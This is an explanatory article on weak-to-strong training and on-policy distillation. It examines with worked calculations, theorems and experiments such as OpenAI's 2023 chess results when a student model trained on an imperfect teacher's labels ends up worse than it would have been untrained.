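# When Learning from an Imperfect Teacher Leaves a Student Worse Off Than Learning Without One

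## What it means to end up worse than with no teacher

In machine learning, a teacher is the source of a training signal and a student is the model that learns from it. The teacher can be a person, another model or a set of written rules. Suppose a shop wants to sort its incoming emails into complaints and everything else. It has a large language model that handles text well but hasn't been trained on what this shop counts as a complaint. A temporary worker labels ten thousand old emails in a hurry, getting some wrong, and an engineer adjusts the model until its answers match the labels. The worker is the teacher and the language model is the student.

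A student usually gains even from an imperfect teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large models on labels from much smaller ones, and the students outscored their teachers in nearly every setting. The usual explanation is that a large model picks up most of the skill during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text, so the labels only have to show it which task to do.

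But a student can also lose skill it already has. Suppose the shop's model would have sorted 90% of the emails correctly with no training on the worker's marks, and 80% of those marks are right. A student that copied the marks perfectly would score 80%. One that copied them imperfectly might score 85%, which is better than its teacher but five points worse than it would have scored without that training.

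There is some evidence that a weak teacher can leave a student worse off. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2025) reports that some of weak teachers' labels harm the models that train on them. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) points to theoretical models and reasoning experiments in which a weaker model's outputs degrade a stronger student. In the paper's own experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-3.5-Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from its weaker teachers.

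### Labels and policies

Fine-tuning on a teacher's labels is the simpler kind of training. It adjusts a pretrained model's parameters to make the teacher's answers to a set of inputs more probable. When the teacher is less capable than the student, researchers call this weak-to-strong training. Most experiments follow a recipe from Burns and colleagues. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels to create the teacher, which then labels new examples for a larger student to train on. A second copy of the student trains on correct labels, and its score, called the ceiling, measures what the large model can do without the teacher's errors.

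A policy is a rule that gives every available action a probability in every situation. In a game, the actions are moves. In a language model, each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the situation is all the text so far. *Distilling Policy Distillation* (Czarnecki, Pascanu and colleagues, 2019) defines policy distillation as training a student to match a teacher's probabilities. These give the student more information than a single label would, because they also show how close the second most likely action was to the most likely one.

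Either the teacher or the student can supply the situations the student trains on. If the teacher writes the text, the student learns to continue the teacher's sentences, but in use it has to continue its own, including any mistakes. In on-policy distillation (OPD), the student therefore writes the text or takes the actions, and the teacher scores each step. Czarnecki and colleagues compared the two approaches in a thousand randomly generated grid worlds. Students that chose their own moves during training ended up closer to the teacher in the situations they later reached.

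*On-Policy Distillation*, a guide to the method from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Training on reward alone is like playing without a coach, where the only feedback is whether you won. Training on the teacher's text is like watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions a novice will rarely reach. OPD is like having a coach grade each of your own moves, from blunder to brilliant, though the analogy assumes that the coach is right.

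### Three teacher-free baselines

To show that a teacher harmed a student, a study needs a baseline for how well the student performs without the teacher. Studies use three such baselines, and the same student can count as harmed under one but not another.

One baseline is the student's score before it learns from the teacher, when prompted as well as possible. A careless prompt lowers this score and makes the teacher look more helpful than it is. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) found that a strong model scored far lower when it received only the question than when the prompt included worked examples from a weaker model. The weaker model was the teacher, so the better prompt was not strictly teacher-free.

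Another baseline is the same student trained by an unsupervised method, with no outside labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method, which searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other, then fine-tunes the model on that set. On two tasks, judging claims about common misconceptions and checking solutions to word problems, this matched training on correct labels. The untrained model often did no better than random guessing on the same benchmarks, even with a heavily optimised prompt. Because the gap is so wide, a student trained on mediocre human labels can do much better than the untrained model and still do worse than the unsupervised one.

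The remaining baseline is the student trained on reward alone. The model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer against a reference or runs a test, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. This training uses no teacher, but it is still supervised, because someone wrote the reference answers or tests, and these provide outside information about what is right that is often better than the teacher's. If a student taught by the teacher does worse than this baseline, it learned from a worse source of supervision, which is a milder finding than doing worse than it did before training.

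Students often do better with a teacher than without one. Thinking Machines quote figures from the Qwen3 developers for a student that began at 55.0% on AIME'24, a competition mathematics test. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6%, while OPD raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of the computing time. The student had already trained on a teacher's text before either stage, so only the last stage of the reinforcement learning baseline used reward alone.

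Another way to do without the teacher is to train the student directly on a few correct labels, if they exist. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) measures this comparison with the outperforming ratio, which is the error of the student trained on the few correct labels divided by the error of the student trained on the teacher's labels. A ratio below 1 means the student did worse with the teacher's labels.

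Studies differ in which of these comparisons they report. Lang and colleagues' main result tables contain no teacher-free score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tested both an optimised prompt and an unsupervised method alongside training on weak labels. Papers on OPD for mathematics tend to have a reward-only run for comparison, since the answers are easy to check.

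### The performance gap recovered

The usual headline number in weak-to-strong work ignores all of these baselines. Burns and colleagues introduced the performance gap recovered (PGR) for OpenAI's 2023 experiments:

PGR = (trained student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as it would have if every label had been correct.

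If a teacher scores 60%, a student trained on its labels scores 70%, and the ceiling is 90%, the student has gained 10 of the 30 points between the teacher and the ceiling. The PGR is therefore one third, which looks like a modest success. But if the untrained student, properly prompted, scored 75%, training lowered its score by five points. The PGR is still one third because the formula doesn't include the student's starting score. Replacing the teacher's score in the formula with the untrained student's gives (70 − 75) / (90 − 75), or minus one third.

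A negative PGR can also mislead, because it shows only that the student scored below its teacher, not that the teaching harmed it. Lang and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to teach the much larger Qwen-14B to answer yes-or-no reading questions. The teacher scored 64.91% and the ceiling was 89.91%. One version of the student, trained with an added term that rewards it for keeping its own confident answers, scored 62.22%, a PGR of about −11%. The labels raised Qwen-14B's score by twelve points if it had been guessing at 50% before training, but lowered it by eight if a good prompt would have gotten it to 70%. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) also compares a student with its teacher, in image recognition, and reports that the student scored lower on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

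PGR also has smaller problems. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) treats PGR as invalid wherever the teacher outscores the ceiling, since the gap to recover is then negative. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* reports accuracy in the main text and PGR only in an appendix, because the differences in PGR between teachers gave no meaningful insight.

PGR was designed to show whether a student goes beyond imitating its teacher, and it does. It leaves out how well the student does without training, but this mattered little when untrained models were poor at the tasks. Burns and colleagues tried plain prompting on seven language tasks and found low accuracy at most model sizes, but drastically better accuracy for the largest. The omission matters more as models get better at tasks through prompting alone, because a bad teacher can then cause a larger loss,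 which PGR doesn't measure.

### Random and systematic error

Two teachers with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of damage. In a version of the shop example, every batch of ten emails contains the same ten kinds of message, and two workers each mark seven of the ten correctly.

One of them is merely tired, so the three mistakes in each batch fall on random kinds of email. Over many batches, every kind of email gets the right mark about seven times in ten, so a student that uses the most common mark for each kind scores ten out of ten. This is random error, and its effect largely disappears with enough data.

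The other worker marks every email containing the word "refund" as a complaint. Four of the ten kinds of email mention refunds, but three of those are routine questions about how refunds work, so the worker marks the same three kinds wrong every time. Taking the majority mark for each kind does not correct these mistakes, however many batches the worker marks. A student that learns "refund means complaint" matches the worker's marks perfectly and scores seven out of ten. Mistakes that follow a pattern the student can learn are called systematic errors. If the student would have scored nine without training, training has lowered its score by two.

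Burns and colleagues tested the contrast with simple classifiers built on a language model's internal features. When the teacher used a subset of the student's features, the student could reproduce the teacher's mistakes exactly, and it ended up scarcely better than the teacher. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were only as accurate as that teacher's, the student was substantially more accurate than the labels it had trained on. They also flipped the labels of the longest questions, an easy pattern to learn, and students fitted those errors much faster than a weak model's natural errors.

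Real teachers fall between the two workers, probably nearer the second. A small model makes more mistakes on hard questions than on easy ones, and people share misconceptions. So a teacher's accuracy alone is a poor guide to the harm it can do.

### Forward KL, reverse KL and the teacher advantage

Policy distillation normally uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when the two agree and can be computed in two directions. Forward KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's token probability to the student's, over the teacher's choices. Reverse KL swaps the teacher and student in both the ratio and the average.

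Suppose a student is partway through a sum and the next token must be 7 or 8. The right answer is 7. The student gives 7 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. The teacher, mistaken here, gives them 0.4 and 0.6. With natural logarithms:

forward KL = 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38

reverse KL = 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.33

Reducing either forward or reverse KL to zero makes the student match the teacher, so its probability on the right answer falls from 0.8 to 0.4. The two give different results when the student cannot match the teacher exactly, and they also differ in how fast they pass on the teacher's errors. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) illustrates the first difference with a teacher whose probability distribution has two separate peaks and a student whose distribution can have only one.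 Minimizing forward KL spreads the student's peak across both of the teacher's, including the gap between them where the teacher puts almost no probability, while minimizing reverse KL concentrates it on one.

In OPD, the teacher scores each token the student has written, usually by the teacher advantage, which is the log of the teacher's probability for that token minus the log of the student's. Training makes a token more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the student wrote 7, the advantage is ln 0.4 − ln 0.8, or about −0.69. If it wrote 8, the advantage is ln 0.6 − ln 0.2, or about +1.10. Training therefore makes the right answer, 7, less likely and the wrong answer, 8, more likely, where a verifiable reward would have done the reverse. Averaged over the student's own choices, the teacher advantage is −0.33, which is reverse KL with the sign changed,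 so raising the average advantage at a given point in the text is the same as lowering the reverse KL there.

With only two tokens, lowering one token's probability raises the other's. A real vocabulary has many thousands, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) notes that a negative score then suppresses a token without specifying what should replace it.

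Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means behaviour that is probable under the teacher. That is true, but it is only as useful as the teacher is good. Even a good teacher's scores measure agreement at one point in the text, not correctness. In one of the company's examples, a small model treats a riddle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The larger teacher, which solves the riddle, penalises the tokens where the reasoning goes wrong but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the reasoning before it.

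### Four questions for every case

A claim that a teacher made a student worse may mean that the student fell below its untrained self, an unsupervised version, a version trained on reward alone, or only the teacher. The size of the drop also matters. AIME'24 has thirty problems, so a drop of about three points on a single run is one problem.

Accuracy alone doesn't show why a student ended up worse than it would have without a teacher. It may have copied a pattern of errors, or its correct tokens may keep receiving negative scores, and these problems need different treatments.

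The last item is the check or remedy, and whether anyone measured it against the same baseline. Lang and colleagues train a classifier to predict which questions the student, Qwen-14B, can already answer, and let the student label those itself. On the yes-or-no questions with GPT-2 as teacher, the student scored 68.64% with this method, compared with 65.89% after ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's labels. This comparison does not show whether the method beats leaving the student alone.

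## A case that can be calculated: simple students fitted to a teacher's labels

The effect of an imperfect teacher is easiest to see in a student with a single number to learn. The calculation that follows is an illustration, not a result from the literature. Before training, the student's estimate is off by *a* and the teacher's is off by *b*. Training moves the student a fraction *s* of the way towards the teacher, so its error becomes:

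error = (1 − s)a + sb

If a = 1 and b = −2, the student starts one too high and the teacher is two too low. The teacher's error is larger, but a little training still helps because the truth lies between them. At s = 1/3 the student is exactly right. At s = 2/3 it is one too low, as far from the truth as it began, and beyond that it is worse off than with no teacher. If instead b = 2, both start too high, and the student's error is 1 + s, which grows with every step of training.

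Training usually proceeds in small steps. If each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, then with b = −2 the student's error is −0.03 after four steps and −1.06 after eleven. Whether the same labels help or harm the student therefore depends on when training stops.

Now add random error to the labels. Each label is off by b plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, and the student moves towards the average of n labels. Its expected squared error is:

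((1 − s)a + sb)² + 9s²/n

At s = 1/3 the first term is zero and the second is 1/n. A single label therefore gives an expected squared error of 1, no better than no training, while a hundred labels bring it down to 0.01. At s = 1 the formula gives 4 + 9/n, which never falls below 4 because b is a systematic error.

A real model has many numbers to learn, and training moves some of them further than others. A teacher that is more accurate overall can therefore make the student worse, which can't happen when there is only one number to learn. Suppose there are two numbers, and the untrained student is off by 3 on the first and 1 on the second, while the teacher is off by 0 and 2. The squared errors add up to 10 for the student and 4 for the teacher. If training moves only the second number, the student copies the teacher where the teacher is less accurate, and its total squared error rises to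 13.

Most theorems about weak-to-strong training concern linear students, which multiply each feature of an input by a weight and add up the results. These theorems in effect give the size of s in each direction. For example, *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of such a student into a mismatch between the two models' features, noise passed on by the teacher, and error from the student's own training.

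In nearly all of these theorems, success means that the student beats its teacher. In most of them, the student also starts with weights at or near zero, so before training it guesses at random or always answers zero, which is a much easier baseline to beat than a pretrained language model.

### How many labels the student sees

In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) give teacher and student the same linear model, with p weights. The teacher fits noisy labels. The student then fits m of the teacher's answers exactly, using the smallest weights that can. If m is at least p, the teacher's own rule is the only one that fits all the answers, so the student copies it, including its errors.

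With fewer labels, the student learns only part of the teacher's rule, losing some of the signal and some of the error. It keeps more of the teacher's weights on features that vary a lot across examples. If the signal is concentrated in those features and the error is elsewhere, losing part of the rule helps on balance. If all features vary equally, the student loses signal and error at the same rate and cannot beat its teacher.

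Zeinalpour and Najafi make this precise in the limit of very many features, assuming that the variance of the i-th feature falls as i to the power −α. When α is between 1 and 2, the student beats the teacher if the number of labels, m, is any fixed fraction of p less than one. When α is between 2 and about 2.41, m must also exceed a critical fraction of p. An intermediate number of labels is therefore best, because a student with too few misses the signal and one with too many reproduces the teacher's mistakes. If the student has more features than its teacher, extra labels hurt only when the number of labels, rather than the number of student features, is the bottleneck.

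All of these comparisons are with the teacher rather than with an untrained student. At the low end of the range, the student has hardly moved from zero, so it falls short of the teacher mostly because it has had too little training. The high end matters more here. Only one rule fits p or more labels, so a linear student trained to convergence reaches the teacher's rule from any starting point, even a good one. If the teacher is worse than the untrained student, training makes the student worse.

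More labels can also help a student succeed despite a nearly useless teacher. Wu and Sahai (2025) study yes-or-no classification with far more features than examples in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*. One hidden feature determines the true answer, and it stands out more among the student's features than among the teacher's. The teacher trains on n correct labels, still does barely better than a coin flip, and then labels m new examples, where m is n raised to a power above 1. The student fits all of these labels, again with the smallest possible weights.

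As n grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% if m is above a certain power of n and 50% if m is below it. The student's score for a new example is λ times the hidden feature plus random noise, which gives an accuracy of ½ + arctan(λ)/π. Accuracy is 53% when λ is 0.1, 75% when λ is 1, and 97% when λ is 10. As n grows, λ increases without limit above the threshold and shrinks to zero below it.

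When the student fails here, it only guesses, as would a student with all its weights at zero. The theorem therefore proves that such teaching can be useless, but not that it can do harm. When the student succeeds, it does beat some baselines that use no teacher. Under the theorem's conditions, principal component analysis, an unsupervised method that finds the directions in which data vary most, cannot recover the hidden structure. In part of the range where the student succeeds, the same student trained on the n correct labels instead would also only guess. The theorem also caps m, and Wu and Sahai expect the student to start imitating its teacher once labels far outnumber features.

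A model that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, can still do well on new examples, which statisticians call benign overfitting. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a more general condition for it. The student does well if little of what the teacher failed to learn lies in the directions that dominate the student's features, because the student would copy the failure in those directions.

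*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves results for a nonlinear student, a small two-layer network. Each input resembles an image cut into three patches, two carrying signals about the class and one carrying noise. Some signals are easy and others are hard. The hard ones can appear with either sign for the same class, so a linear teacher's responses to them cancel out. The teacher guesses on examples that contain only hard signals but labels the others almost perfectly. The student can learn hard signals from examples that contain both kinds, because the easy signal lets the teacher label those examples correctly.

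When labels are scarce, the student fits them mainly by memorising noise. Whether it also learns the hard signals depends on this quantity:

n p² h⁴ / (σ⁴ d)

Here n is the number of teacher labels, p the share of examples with both kinds of signal, h the strength of the hard signal, σ the strength of the noise and d the size of each patch. When the expression is above one constant, the student's error is close to zero. When it is below another constant, the error is at least 0.12 times the share of hard-only examples. The paper calls this second case harmful overfitting.

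The name suggests more harm than the theorem proves. In the paper's simulation, 30% of examples are hard-only, so the theorem guarantees an error of at least 3.6%. The teacher's error was about 15%, and an untrained network's would be 50%. The theorem rules out near-perfect performance, but a student could meet its definition of harm and still outperform both. In the simulation, a student trained on 75 labels performed close to its teacher's level, and one trained on 2,000 performed better.

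### When training stops

With 20,000 labels, the student in the same simulation instead became almost perfect early on, while it still disagreed with many of the teacher's labels, and then got worse as it learned to fit them. Oh and colleagues prove the first of these results, that with enough labels there is a point in training at which the student gives the true answer for every training example, including those the teacher labelled wrongly, and makes almost no errors on new ones.

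They observed but did not prove that, after the early peak, accuracy often fell to the teacher's level or below. The comparison is again with the teacher. Their explanation is that an example stops influencing training once the student's prediction matches its label. Correctly labelled examples soon have little effect, while the hard, wrongly labelled ones continue to affect training until the student unlearns the hard signals.

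They also ran a test on pairs of handwritten digits, some dimmed to 2% of their brightness to make them hard. With 500 labels, the student averaged 84.6% and its teacher 86.1%. With 1,000, the student was ahead, at 88.3% to the teacher's 85.9%, and with 2,500 its lead shrank to less than a point. The pattern fits the theory, but the deficit at 500 labels is weak evidence of harm, because the student's scores had a standard deviation of about four points over five runs.

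*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) analyses early stopping in networks whose first layer is random and fixed. The student learns the components of the true rule first and the errors due to the teacher's particular random features later, so stopping in between can cut the student's error to the order of the square of the teacher's. But if the true rule has a component that the teacher lacks the capacity to learn, such as b in the one-number example, no stopping time improves on the teacher by more than a constant factor. Burns and colleagues also saw early stopping help on some language-model tasks.

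Penalizing large weights, like stopping early, keeps the student from moving all the way to the teacher. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse ridge regression, which is linear regression with such a penalty. If the teacher's penalty was at or above its best value, no penalty on the student lets it beat the teacher, because the teacher's weights are already small enough and the student's penalty only shrinks them further. If the teacher's penalty was too light, the student's penalty can correct for it.

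The amount of correction a student needs depends on how much data it has. A student with more examples than weights beats such a teacher with any penalty above zero and below some limit. A student with fewer examples than weights needs a penalty between two limits, and for some teachers no penalty works. These results also compare the student with its teacher.

### When the student's examples differ from the teacher's

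Sometimes unlimited labels and a well-chosen penalty are still not enough. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) considers a teacher and student that learn from different mixtures of examples. For example, they might learn to tell cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. Animals against an unusual background form a minority group. The teacher trains on one set of images with correct but noisy labels, then labels a second set for the student. The minority's share may differ between the two sets.

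The theorem concerns linear regression in which both models could express the true rule exactly, so all the error comes from learning on limited, noisy data. Suppose the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the student has unlimited teacher labels, and the test contains both groups equally. In units of the label noise, the errors are then:

teacher: k + (0.5 − t)²M

student: 1 + (u − t)²M

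The minority's share is t in the teacher's data and u in the student's. M measures how far apart the two groups are in the teacher's features, and k, which is at least 2, measures how complicated the teacher's representation of background is. If u equals t, the student's error is 1 and it always wins.

The paper's example of failure has t = 0.4 and u = 0.1. The last terms become 0.01M for the teacher and 0.09M for the student, so the student's error is larger than the teacher's once M exceeds 12.5(k − 1). With k = 2 and M = 20, the teacher's error is 2.2 and the student's is 2.8. More teacher labels cannot reduce the student's error, because the formula already assumes an unlimited supply.

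This happens because a regression is most reliable near the average of the data it was fitted to, so the teacher's errors are smallest for a mixture like its own. A student that doesn't separate out the background in the same way absorbs the teacher's average error over a different mixture, where that error is larger. So if the teacher learned from unbalanced data, giving the student balanced data can make the student worse. Liu and colleagues found this pattern in four image collections, where the student's advantage over its teacher shrank as the difference between the two shares grew.

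Their remedy is to train the student once in the ordinary way, keep the examples on which it is most confident, and retrain it on those with a loss that penalizes disagreement with the teacher less severely. This improved average accuracy over ordinary training on the teacher's labels in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, data mixture and model pair. Neither this result nor the theorem, which compares the student with its teacher, shows whether the student would have been better off untrained. That question has little meaning in these experiments, because training fitted only a final classification layer on top of fixed features, and the model has no useful answers before that layer is trained.

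### Why equally accurate teachers are not equally useful

Mismatched data is one way for a student to take on the wrong part of a teacher's error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, treat the problem in general. They start with a student that learns the closest match to the teacher's labels that its own features allow. Some of the teacher's error takes a form the student can represent, and the student inherits it in full. The rest takes a form it cannot represent, and it filters that out. The student's squared error is therefore:

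student's error = error it would have with perfect labels + inherited part of the teacher's error

In one of Li and Cai's examples, teachers in two situations have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This would happen if the student had an error of 2 with perfect labels, and the teacher's error split into parts of 1 and 4, with the student inheriting only the smaller part in the first situation and only the larger part in the second. They also prove that combining several teachers according to the teachers' own errors can be arbitrarily worse than the best combination, relative to the error that better labels could remove.

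Without correct labels, training a student on each teacher's labels and comparing the results cannot show which teacher is better. The proof uses three features, u, z and v, each of which is +1 or −1 at random. The student can use u and z but not v. One teacher answers 2u + z + v and the other −2u + z − v. The truth is either ½u + v or its negative, and the teacher that is better in one case is worse in the other. The inputs, the teachers' answers and the trained students are identical in both cases, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish the two.

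Li and Cai measure the student's gain over its teacher. For the first teacher, this gain is −1 in one case and +3 in the other. If we calculate the squared errors behind those gains, we can also compare them with the error of a student that has learned nothing and always answers zero.

| Squared error | If the truth is ½u + v | If the truth is −½u − v |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher | 3.25 | 11.25 |
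| Student trained on the first teacher's labels | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 1 | 1 |
| Student that always answers zero | 1.25 | 1.25 |

In both cases, the trained student does far worse than a student that always answers zero. This is true even in the right-hand column, where the trained student beats its teacher by 3. Under a theorem that measured only the gain over the teacher, that case would count as a success. The second teacher's figures are the same with the columns swapped. Even the best mixture of the two teachers' labels gives an error of 2.

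A few correct labels can settle which teacher to use. The expected loss from choosing the wrong mixture of teachers is at most proportional to the number of teachers minus one, divided by the number of correct labels. It does not depend on how many features the student has. A practitioner can use this result to choose among teachers, but still needs to compare the chosen mixture with the untrained student, since every available mixture may be harmful.

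These exact formulas require squared error and a linear student whose settings stay the same for every teacher. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves a looser result that also covers nonlinear students. On average, the student's error is at most the teacher's error, minus the disagreement between them, plus a residual. If the residual is larger than the disagreement, the result no longer guarantees that the student beats the teacher. It doesn't prove that the student does worse, because it only gives an upper limit on the student's error.

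### Students that start with some knowledge

Unlike the students in most of these theorems, language models begin fine-tuning with a great deal of knowledge. Moniri and Hassani show how this can help in another model, where the true rule has an easy part specific to the task and a hard part common to many tasks. The student already knows the hard part from pretraining, but the teacher cannot learn it. After one training step, the student has learned the easy part and still knows the hard part.

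Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come closest to a theorem about the untrained student. In their model the true answer depends on a single direction in the data, and pretraining gives the student a first estimate of it. Let D be the distance between the student's estimate and the truth. Provided the student starts close enough for the theorem to apply, the average training step pulls it towards the truth with a strength of at least:

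μD² − φD

The constant μ measures how steeply the error rises away from the truth, and φ is an upper bound on how much the teacher's systematic errors can distort a step. The expression is positive only when D is greater than φ/μ. At those distances, training on the teacher's labels is sure to bring the student closer to the truth, as long as the steps are small. At smaller distances, the student may move toward the truth or away from it.

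In the one-number example, μ is 1 and φ is the size of the teacher's error, so the critical distance is the teacher's distance from the truth. A student that starts further from the truth than its teacher improves, while one that starts closer may improve for a while, as with b = −2, or get worse from the first step, as with b = 2.

Yao and colleagues present pretraining as a blessing, and it is if success means beating the teacher. They tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. Early checkpoints failed to beat their teachers and later ones succeeded. But a student that knows more at the start has a smaller D, so by the same inequality its teacher must be more accurate before the teacher's labels are sure to help. A model that already does a task well from a prompt alone may start inside the critical distance, where the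 theorem no longer guarantees any improvement.

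## Weak models labelling data for stronger ones: OpenAI's 2023 experiments and Anthropic's 2026 testbed

OpenAI's 2023 experiments show how much a student's starting knowledge matters. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. The models shared an architecture and a pretraining dataset, but training the largest took about ten million times as much computation as training the smallest. The small models stood in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than they are.

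Students nearly always beat their teachers, but in chess, some students with very weak teachers chose worse moves than the same models did without training on the teachers' labels.

### Language questions, chess puzzles and reward modelling

The language tasks came from 22 public datasets covering commonsense reasoning, sentiment, ethics and similar subjects. Burns and colleagues turned each into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer, so guessing scores 50%. The teacher labelled each question with a probability instead of a yes or no. When GPT-4 learned from a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. The PGR rose with both teacher size and student size.

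The chess results were more mixed. Each puzzle, taken from the website Lichess, is a position with one best move, which the model has to write after reading the list of moves so far. Students could recover more than 40% of the gap when the teacher was only a little smaller than the student, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers. For a given teacher, the PGR fell as the student grew, the opposite of the pattern on the language tasks.

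Students did worst at reward modelling. A reward model scores chatbot replies to predict which of two a person would prefer, and developers train the chatbot to raise that score. On the comparisons that OpenAI used for ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when teacher and student were close in size.

The student did better here when it first learned to predict the text of the conversations, without seeing which replies people had preferred. This extra stage raised the PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model had gone through it too. Some of the replies may have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have carried useful information that a weak teacher would lack.

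### Chess students that did worse than the untrained model

The GPT-4 family's pretraining data included chess games between players rated 1800 or higher, and the puzzles used the same notation. A model that has only been pretrained can therefore attempt a puzzle by continuing the game. Prompting a model this way, with no worked examples, is called zero-shot prompting.

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues compared the trained chess students with zero-shot prompting of models of the same size. Some students with much weaker teachers scored lower than the prompted models. These students had lost ability they had before training, so their teachers harmed them by the strictest of the three baselines. Zero-shot accuracy improved with model size, while the accuracy of students with the smallest teachers stayed roughly flat, so the larger of these students fell below the zero-shot baseline.

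The appendix doesn't test why this happened, but several features of the chess set-up would encourage copying. The labels gave only the teacher's most likely move, not how confident the teacher was. Students also made five passes through the puzzles with no early stopping. On the language tasks, they received probabilities, made only two passes through the data, and stopped when their agreement with held-out teacher labels was best. The student also had less to gain in chess, because the prompt already made the task clear.

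Wrong labels may not account for the whole loss. In a separate experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models on correct answers to easy puzzles only. Average accuracy across all puzzles generally rose above the zero-shot level, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher the models did about as well as before or slightly worse. A weak teacher's correct labels are probably concentrated on easy puzzles too, so a student could lose some skill on hard ones even if it learned none of the teacher's mistakes.

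One remedy, bootstrapping, put models of intermediate size between teacher and student. The small model taught a slightly larger one, which then labelled new puzzles for the next larger model, and so on up to the final student. This raised the PGR, especially for the largest students, and accuracy no longer levelled off as student size increased. The higher PGR doesn't show whether every student in the chain recovered its zero-shot score. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

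On seven of the language tasks, the researchers also tried putting five examples with the teacher's labels in the student's prompt, without any training. This worked poorly for small students, but for the largest it matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on thousands of the teacher's labels. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss, described below, generally did better than either.

Burns and colleagues suspect that prompting works better in these experiments than it would on new problems, because the pretraining data probably contained similar questions. If so, an untrained student would be a weaker baseline for tasks that people have never written about. To test whether weak teaching depends on such exposure, they used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for models that had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet scored 56.6%, the better of two students scored 64.2%,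 and the same student trained on correct labels scored 74.9%. The student clearly gained from AlexNet's labels, but it had no useful score before training on them, so this experiment could not have shown weak labels making a student worse.

### How much students copied their teachers' mistakes

With unlimited data, a student trained to match its teacher's labels should reproduce the teacher exactly, as it does in the theorems about linear students. Burns and colleagues saw this begin to happen in their reward models. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the data. It hadn't yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning the pattern of the teacher's errors rather than memorising individual labels.

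Stopping each student at its best point would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling. On language tasks, the gain would have been about 15 points over training to the end, and 10 points over stopping when the student agreed most with held-out teacher labels. But finding the best point requires correct labels, which the developer is assumed not to have. Agreement with the teacher is a poor substitute because it can keep rising while the student learns the teacher's mistakes.

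Students agreed with their teachers often enough to show that they were copying some of their mistakes. If a teacher is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a perfect student would agree with it 70% of the time. If a student agrees 80% of the time, both must be wrong on at least 10% of the questions. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the teacher's accuracy in many experiments, across all three kinds of task.

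Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them, possibly because a pretrained model has trouble reproducing another model's errors from a limited number of examples. To see what would happen if copying were easy, the researchers added a sentence to every language question that gave the teacher's answer and asked what the student thought. The average PGR dropped from about 0.2 to 0.002. Students thus beat their teachers in the ordinary experiments largely because the teachers' errors were hard to predict. People's errors may be easier to predict, since language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing.

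A student can also copy its teacher's mistakes without losing the knowledge needed to correct them. The researchers used correct labels to train simple linear classifiers that read answers from a model's internal activations. The classifiers averaged 72% accuracy when the model had only been pretrained, and 78% when it had also been trained on a weak teacher's labels. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. Training on weak labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though the model's own answers were noticeably less accurate than the classifier's. Using this knowledge requires some correct labels, and the experiment covered language tasks rather than chess, where the harm occurred.

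Burns and colleagues tried to limit imitation by penalizing large weights, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, and restricting the size of the updates with low-rank adaptation. They found no significant improvement from any of these, although penalizing large weights can help a linear student. Training only on the labels the teacher was most confident about helped when about 60% of the labels were right, but stopped being useful once 70% to 80% were right.

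### The confidence loss

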